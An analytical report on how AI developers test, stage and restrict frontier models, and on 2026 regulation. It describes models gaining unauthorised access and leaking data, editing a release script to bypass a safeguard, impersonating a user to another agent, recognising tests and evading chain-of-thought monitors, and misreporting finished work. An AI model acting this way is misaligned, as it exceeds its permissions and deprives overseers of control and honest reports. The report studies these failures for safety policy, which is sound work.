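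Anthropic also blames the small size of the testing group, which could not give the model the variety of work it would be given across the company. A longer check with the same group might not have helped much. Suppose internal use produced 36 incidents in six weeks and the group accounted for 1% of that use. The group would have waited nearly four months, on average, for its first incident. Adding more people would have shortened the wait but also turned the check into the internal deployment it was supposed to precede.

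The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic concluded in a later review that the team should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier version of the model, to fix any problems with them before the 24 hours began.

The replay of real prompts may have made up for some of this, but staff had presumably written those prompts for older models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they gave it more freedom and supervised it less, so the replay was subject to the same distribution shift that limits OpenAI's deployment simulation.

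Anthropic had some warning from training, where similar behaviour was more common. For much of training, a monitoring tool flagged the model in about 0.2% of episodes for gaining access it was not supposed to have. At that rate, a reviewer would need only about 1,500 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a case. Before the internal release, Anthropic had noticed some loosely similar behaviour but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. OpenAI was similarly unsure how much weight to give its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

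The team's main finding may still have been right. Anthropic remains fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks, though by unacceptable means, and that no version was pursuing a hidden goal. The testers had looked hardest for betrayal, but most of the misbehaviour that followed was reckless.

### Retraining, restricted release and a quiet pilot

Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response to the incidents. It believes the final version is greatly improved and has not seen the same severe misbehaviour or deception from it, although the model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Internal use exposed the problem while Anthropic could still retrain the model. But by then the model had leaked material and interrupted employees' expensive experiments, which monitoring software could not prevent because it only read the records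 afterwards.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. Its main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not the incidents. The company's safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic did urge its partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

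A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. This is weak evidence that retraining had worked, because the outside users who had received earlier versions of the model also reported nothing serious. If internal use produced 36 incidents, a pilot with 1% as much use of the same versions would produce 0.36 on average and have a 70% chance of producing none. With 10% as much use, the chance of none would fall to about 3%. Anthropic does not give the size of the pilot. The result also depends on what partners noticed and chose to report, whereas automated monitoring covered Anthropic's internal use.

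Anthropic's own records are better evidence of improvement, since the same monitoring covered both the earlier versions and the final one. But Anthropic does not say how much use each version received, and the final version had been available for less than six weeks. Anthropic had also added controls after some of the early incidents, which may explain part of the decline.

### What a clean assessment can establish

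Reckless acts tend to leave evidence, but a model with a hidden goal might avoid leaving any. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) addresses this possibility and puts the risk of harmful actions by the model itself at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argues that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued a hidden goal.

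Redwood Research questions how much such an assessment can establish. It does not consider current assessments critical to the decision to deploy, because it already expected models at this level to be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On this view, most of the reassurance comes from beliefs held before the tests, as it did for Littlewood and Strigini's observer of a failure-free program. A developer relying on such beliefs could make the right decision about Mythos Preview and still have no reliable way to judge a more dangerous successor.

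Evaluation awareness weakens the inference. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was privately considering whether it was being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos Preview did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. But every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, so the institute could not rule out that the models would behave differently outside a test.

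Anthropic relies on two arguments in addition to tests. First, its earlier models had been in heavy use without showing signs of hidden goals, and it believes they lacked the skill to conceal such goals for long. Second, when its researchers tried to create misaligned models on purpose, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Anthropic admits that both arguments are weaker for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases and the experiments used much less capable models.

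Anthropic also acknowledges that a model could in principle decide that it must not be caught, and do nothing noticeable for many months after public release. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6. A staged deployment would not catch such a model either, because the model would show no misbehaviour at any stage until it acted.

Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. In a revision three days later, Anthropic (2026) clarified that a test of its training monitor had covered one key component, not the whole system.

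Tests can also easily miss more ordinary misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models, chiefly Anthropic's, that do sloppy work and oversell the results. The author often gives them very difficult or long-running tasks whose results are hard to check, and thinks this makes the problems more common and more visible. Such tasks are expensive to build into an evaluation.

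### Later models

Anthropic said it would repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools staff actually use. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has a section on such a check. The company may have repeated it without saying so. In a review Anthropic requested of the June alignment assessment, Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment does not describe every problem found and fixed during development.

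The June card does include honesty tests on Anthropic's own infrastructure, which are closer to real work. Every Claude model in those tests sometimes hid that it had seen data it was not supposed to use.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse, to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Before the release, Anthropic found in internal use that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, again in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. The company had now found the fault twice by monitoring its staff's use. It had not eliminated the fault, but judged the remaining risk low enough for a public release.

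The rate was probably lower with Fable 5.1, and automatic controls stopped some of the attempts. In one case, a second agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from a person. Fable 5.1 started another agent and wrote instructions to it in the user's name, falsely claiming that the user had written the review. A program that checks commands before they run blocked the attempt.

Anthropic says its automated audit still covers very long tasks and several agents working together relatively thinly. It has added measures of attempts to escape a sandbox. But it considers some behaviour too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test sessions, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

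Outside testers have since found problems that Anthropic's evaluations missed. In one of thousands of trials, a partner saw Fable 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test, which nobody had recognised at the time. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity.

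More serious failures occurred during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

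Anthropic's accounts differ on who caught the July incidents. In the September card, Anthropic credits external evaluators, but in a separate assessment it says it found the incidents itself after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, about seven months after it happened, even though a record had existed all along. An evaluation can expose outsiders to harm before any release, and its records help only if someone examines them.

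Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among that month's disclosures a case of unrestricted agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

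Monitoring matters especially for Anthropic's Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to use it only internally, so no later stage will expose it to a wider range of users.

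## GPT-6 Astra released in stages, GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, in stages and with new controls. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of faults found internally. OpenAI published a great deal of evidence about GPT-6 Astra but very little about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Delays and internal checks

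GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The policy therefore required safeguards for internal deployment as well as public release.

OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had no part in the incident, but the company paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and delayed parts of its release to strengthen the safeguards.

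OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block a model of this class from internal use. It then restricted use of the model for a period before letting most staff run it as a coding agent. Anthropic had followed much the same sequence with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's monitoring covered all of the model's tool use and could page a person with the power to stop the work.

### Half as many serious flags

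Before the release, OpenAI ran a deployment simulation on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced a new final turn for every task. A monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without the user's approval, and level 4 covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan.

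GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at level 4. If the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, a gap of 39 flags would be nearly four standard deviations, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

Most of the cases OpenAI describes involve the model acting without permission. One user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an urgent change released from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so the model edited the release script to make an exception.

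Less serious flags, typically for overstating confidence or success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62% in the model that OpenAI released. But that model searched for passwords and access keys more often than its predecessor.

The comparison depends on the monitor detecting misbehaviour equally well in both models. OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the monitor recognised 90% of the older model's serious actions but only 42% of the newer one's, the true numbers would be equal. A gap that large seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement.

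Evaluation awareness also complicates the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of it in 2.8% of the simulated tasks, less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's rate. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness missing from their written reasoning might.

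### Tests of agent safety

OpenAI also tested both models in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model misbehaved. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI made the situations deliberately difficult and switched off many of the usual safeguards.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
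|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that an automatic reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

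GPT-6 Astra did better in every row, and OpenAI built the first two tests after training, so the model could not have been trained on them. The last two rows show that its advantage was smaller under realistic conditions, shrinking from a factor of 5.5 to 2.7 with the instructions on asking first, which users get by default.

The third test imitates the Hugging Face incident by placing a vulnerable service next to a problem that the model can hardly solve. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 48% instead of 55.4%, but both figures are far above zero. OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra's clean result comes from two planted services and doesn't show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

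UK AISI simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included creating fake identities and trying to get malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A developer relying only on the planted services would have recorded a perfect score for staying within bounds.

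UK AISI's runs put no real system at risk, and the model often suspected this. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger, but UK AISI could not yet tell whether that was the case. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one scenario, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. But the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not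 substantial evidence either way.

### The order of access

The first users outside OpenAI were a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days".

OpenAI had announced the second step before it could learn anything from the first, which looks more like a queue than staged deployment. Still, a few days could have produced useful evidence. At the rate in the simulation, 4,800 tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one serious case. If the real rate were double that, the number of serious cases in about 14,000 tasks would be, on average, three standard deviations above the forecast. These figures assume that outside organisations used the model much as OpenAI's staff did, but OpenAI warns that the two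 kinds of use differ.

OpenAI staged the model's most dangerous abilities more cautiously. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes the company as saying the launch version would find and repair security flaws in code but refuse to write working demonstrations of an attack. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This limits the harm a misuser could do in the early stages, even if the number of ordinary users grows quickly.

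### Monitoring that can stop a task

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to all tool use by outside customers. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends.

A monitor of this kind can prevent some harm, whereas Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview only by reviewing records afterwards. But OpenAI expected its monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

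The monitor works least well when the model's written reasoning is least informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor did, and can sometimes avoid detection when researchers instruct it to try. Monitors that also have access to the model's actions perform considerably better. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer.

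### How OpenAI and its critics read the evidence

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. It argued that improvement across so many tests, some unlike anything in training, was evidence that the model would also behave better in new situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

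Gonzales (2026), in the eWeek article *GPT-6 Astra*, described an uncomfortable trade-off in which the company was reporting better alignment while its researchers seemed to be growing less able to see the model's reasoning. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was harsher, writing that GPT-6 Astra had seemed "pretty misaligned". He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so a new model that only matches the old one's scores is probably less aligned.

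The published evidence supports OpenAI's comparison fairly well. GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, in the simulation and in Apollo's scenario, and evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain all of that. It is much less clear how safe the model is in absolute terms. UK AISI's 12% and OpenAI's 0% came from the same model, and nobody knows which scenario is closer to the situations it will face in use.

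### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal, which had interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, published the most detailed account.

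Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the Journal's description of two faults in the model. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. A user who receives a false account of the work is less likely to notice an unauthorised action.

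The new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the limits of the task, so the faults may have been a side effect of the improvement. Claude Mythos Preview had shown a similar pattern, as most of its serious incidents began when it met an obstacle.

OpenAI itself decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and press accounts don't name a person or committee responsible. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company would focus on improving the safety of future models and might still release GPT-6.1 Astra later. Four weeks afterwards, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which was tested on whether it obeyed restrictions and was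 honest with users.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear public case of a developer catching a problem before release. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was relatively easy, however, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and already on sale, so customers lost an improvement but kept a working product. Airbus had a similar advantage when it withdrew L104, because airlines could go back to the earlier software. A developer would have more to lose by cancelling its first model in a new class.

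### What OpenAI has not made public

OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, so nobody outside the company can compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

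The threshold is not public either. OpenAI's phrase suggests that the model narrowly missed it, but outsiders can't tell whether it was a fixed rate, a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, or a judgement by senior staff. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but argued in the same collection that such decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached its decision.

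It is also unclear whether a test or a member of staff found the problem first. The reports mention internal testing, which could cover both. If the alignment tests found the problem before staff had the model, the case is evidence for pre-release testing. If it emerged when employees gave the model real work, the first stage of a staged deployment caught it.

A test could have found this behaviour if its tasks had contained the kinds of obstacle that provoked it. If GPT-6.1 Astra took serious unauthorised actions twice as often as GPT-6 Astra had in the simulation, running about 43,000 tasks through each model would give an even chance of showing a gap of at least three standard deviations. OpenAI had already run a larger simulation than that.

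OpenAI could publish more through its voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It introduced the scheme twelve days before the cancellation and describes it in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The first six reports covered behaviour from the previous six months.

### The follow-up, GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. The results on the two faults were mixed. OpenAI reports in the system card's overview, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of its work as an agent. This suggests that the tendency to act without permission had returned to roughly the earlier level.

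The new model was still more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. For example, an agent might be unable to run the tests on its new code and report the job as finished without mentioning the tests. This resembles the second fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody can say how much of that fault remained without that model's rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, whose name suggests it measures this behaviour. OpenAI had already listed the test on 7 October, nine days after the cancellation, in the card for an update to *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI may have developed it in response to GPT-6.1 Astra or may already have been working on it.

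OpenAI withheld one model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a measure of honesty, then released another that also did worse. The released model's decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have accepted it because the model lacked the withheld model's other fault. Either way, OpenAI evidently did not require each new model to match its predecessor on every safety measure.

The retest may also be weaker evidence than the original tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Barez had raised a related concern about GPT-6.1 Astra. Training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests.

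An outside examiner made one well-documented catch before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses the model's potential for biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. One early variant, with the separate safety classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected variant refused every such request. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the problem affected one layer of protection and might not have reached users.

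By early December GPT-6.2 Astra had been on public release for less than three weeks, too short a time to draw firm conclusions from production use. Production use is also likely to reveal unauthorised commands more readily than obstacles left out of reports, because a monitor can check the record of a command against the user's instructions. Finding an omitted obstacle requires knowing what went wrong during the task, and a user who believes the work is finished may have no reason to look.

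## Approval before release or gradual release: the arguments and the rules of 2026

OpenAI decided on its own to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, using a threshold it has not published, and seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra without needing permission from any American regulator. Some writers want a public authority to approve the most capable models before release. Others say gradual release is the better way to find faults. A third group argues that public release is too late for the main check under either arrangement.

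### The case for approval

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the results of required tests and approved it. One argument for treating frontier models this way is that some harms are permanent. Gradual release lets developers learn from failures, but that doesn't help if the first failure is an epidemic that someone started with a model's advice.

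The other argument concerns incentives. Suppose releasing a model a month early earns its developer $100 million and adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs society $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so society would be better off if the developer waited. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, its expected loss is only $50 million, so an early release looks profitable. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap exists whenever a company can do more damage than it can pay for. Regulators have the opposite bias, since the public blames them for a harmful product they approved and seldom notices a good one they delayed.

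In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug regulation would work for AI. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed compound, a model changes with every update and new tool, so it is hard to say which product the regulator has approved. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms. Those harms may also spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may share responsibility for it between training and final use. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

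*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable. It proposes two approvals for the largest projects, one before training and one before deployment, but recommends that governments take several steps before applying such a system to frontier models.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment. It argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that laboratory work cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so developers have to learn from real use. Staff use of Claude Mythos Preview supports this argument, because it revealed behaviour that a day of expert testing had missed. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that developers learn little from real use if they measure the wrong thing.

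The term "staged release" originally meant publishing successively larger versions of a model. In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 this way, starting with a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published sample outputs from all four sizes, so that researchers could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is little evidence that staging helped, because a full release in February might have caused no trouble either.

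Developers now usually stage a release by hosting the model on their own servers and limiting who can use it at first. This adds little if the developer's tests bring out every dangerous ability, its safeguards resist attack and its monitoring catches misuse, but it becomes valuable when any of these protections is weak. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs, which suggests that developers' own tests still miss a good deal.

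The benefit of gradual release also depends on how much better a new model is than those already on sale. A slightly better model brings few new dangers, so releasing it in stages helps little. The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large, which made a cautious first stage more useful.

An early stage also has to meaningfully restrict what the model can do or how many untrusted people can use it. A developer could withhold fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain the model, or the software that lets the model work for hours with tools. The developer could also admit few enough untrusted users to watch them all closely. Giving some customers the same product a few days before the rest does neither.

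### The case for an earlier boundary

Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys, but METR argues that a powerful AI model can harm the public before anyone sells it. METR is concerned about theft, misbehaviour during internal use, and secret misuse by employees. Governments require laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to have strong security long before any product exists, and METR wants similar rules for AI. It also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle.

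Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further in July 2026, writing that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The Hugging Face break-in that month supports his view, since OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models involved was a research prototype never intended for public release. A check at public release would not have covered it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that a State Department spokesman said in October that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing.

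Hobbhahn's claim is too strong for some kinds of harm. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was dangerous because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and it could have done little damage inside OpenAI. METR itself considers tests before public release probably necessary, since they can prevent much misuse by outsiders. But for an agent that oversteps its instructions, the moment it first gets tools and a network connection matters more than public release.

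A regulator that steps in before training has no model to test, but it could inspect the developer's facilities. It could try to break out of the isolated test environment, check who can copy the weights, and plant a violation to see whether the monitors detect it. This resembles Littlewood and Strigini's suggestion of making the surrounding system safe enough to tolerate unreliable software. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure enclosure for something much smarter than its builders.

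### What an approval could certify

An aircraft inspector compares a design with detailed airworthiness rules. No comparable rules exist for language models, and each obvious candidate has problems.

A regulator could set a maximum rate of serious misbehaviour. But any measured rate, such as GPT-6 Astra's 0.063% in simulated coding tasks, depends on how strict the monitor is and how hard the tasks are. Developers could choose favourable tests unless the regulator supplied them, and could train their models to pass any tests the regulator published.

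Approval rules could instead require each model to be at least as safe as the one before, much as the FDA compares a new medical device with an older one. This works badly when a model gets worse in one respect but holds steady or improves in most others, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. An examiner would need to decide how much improvement in some respects makes up for a decline in another.

Another possibility is a limit on dangerous abilities, but the usual tests for these are becoming less useful. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, their developers may be training on the test. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $2 million, and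 EquiStamp would have to outbid hostile governments. Even a perfect measure of hacking skill would not show whether a model hacks without permission.

For now, a regulator could certify a developer's procedures more credibly than a model's safety. It could confirm that the developer had run specified tests, let outsiders repeat them and dealt with any faults found. The flight software standard DO-178C is similar, although the 737 MAX showed that developers can carefully implement a mistaken requirement.

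### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer roll back the release. It also loses most of the methods that make a canary release informative, because conversations no longer pass through its servers and it cannot monitor them, count them or compare early users with later ones.

Two weaker forms of staging remain. A developer can publish a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and hold back the larger one if people misuse the first. The smaller version gives little warning of abilities that only the larger one has. A developer can also run the full model on its own servers for some months before publishing it.

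The second approach reveals many ordinary faults, but the product it tests differs from the one people later download. The developer's classifiers and monitors stay on its servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. SecureBio found, for example, that the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra reliably refused dangerous requests only with its full safeguards in place. OpenAI did not publish those weights. If it had, months of reassuring results from the protected version would have been weak evidence about the safety of the downloadable one.

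Approval fits downloadable models better, because publishing one is a single, final decision. The examiner would have to assess the model as a skilled user might modify it, with its refusals trained away and better tools attached. That assessment could go out of date, since someone might later invent a tool that makes the same weights more dangerous, and the regulator could not revoke the copies. A national regulator also could not stop its citizens from downloading a model published abroad.

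### Who bears the risk of an early stage

Users who encounter a fault in an ordinary canary release only need to reload the web page. Participants in a drug trial face greater danger, but they learn the risks beforehand and doctors monitor them. Early users of a language model may have neither protection. In an A/B test, for example, users often do not know which version wrote the answer.

Testing may also put people outside the test at risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. METR objects that developers who build powerful models in secret endanger the public without its knowledge or consent.

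Early access also brings benefits, but they may not go to everyone who bears the risks. A bank that receives a model early can repair its software before attackers have the same tool, while everyone else bears part of the risk that the model leaks. Approval distributes risk differently, because if a regulator holds back a useful security model for six months, organisations that could have used it to find flaws remain exposed to those flaws.

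Monitored internal use seems the fairest first stage, because the company that expects to profit from a model also bears much of the damage it causes. For example, Mythos Preview interrupted expensive experiments that were Anthropic's own. The argument fails once a model can reach the internet, so the security of the test environment matters a great deal.

### What the rules require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government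 helps to select. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework on time. The framework looks more like staged deployment than certification, with the government as the first stage and trusted partners as the second. It tests only models' cybersecurity capabilities, so a model that lies about its work could receive the same result as an honest one.

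The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models by it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for choosing partners. Outside assessors would add time and cost but could find mistakes that a classified process would hide.

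State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Under the law, large developers must publish a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers some of the danger that METR describes.

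SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

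The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can later demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply.

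| Rule | Main duties before release | Main duties after release | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | None; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | None | The NSA, in secret |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days | Mostly the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Mostly the developer |
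| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Mostly the developer |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test the model and reduce its risks | Report serious incidents | The Act in general terms, the code in detail |

None of these rules amounts to certification of a frontier model, because none requires an authority to decide before release that the model meets a stated standard. The EU comes closest because it makes testing compulsory, but the developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act does require something like certification for specified high-risk uses, such as hiring software. Providers of these systems must complete a conformity assessment before sale, though in many cases they do it themselves.

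The Illinois audits take place once a year rather than at each model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled its successor and released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks, so an annual audit could come after several such decisions. It might still reveal that a company had ignored its own framework, which would be useful to know before the next release.

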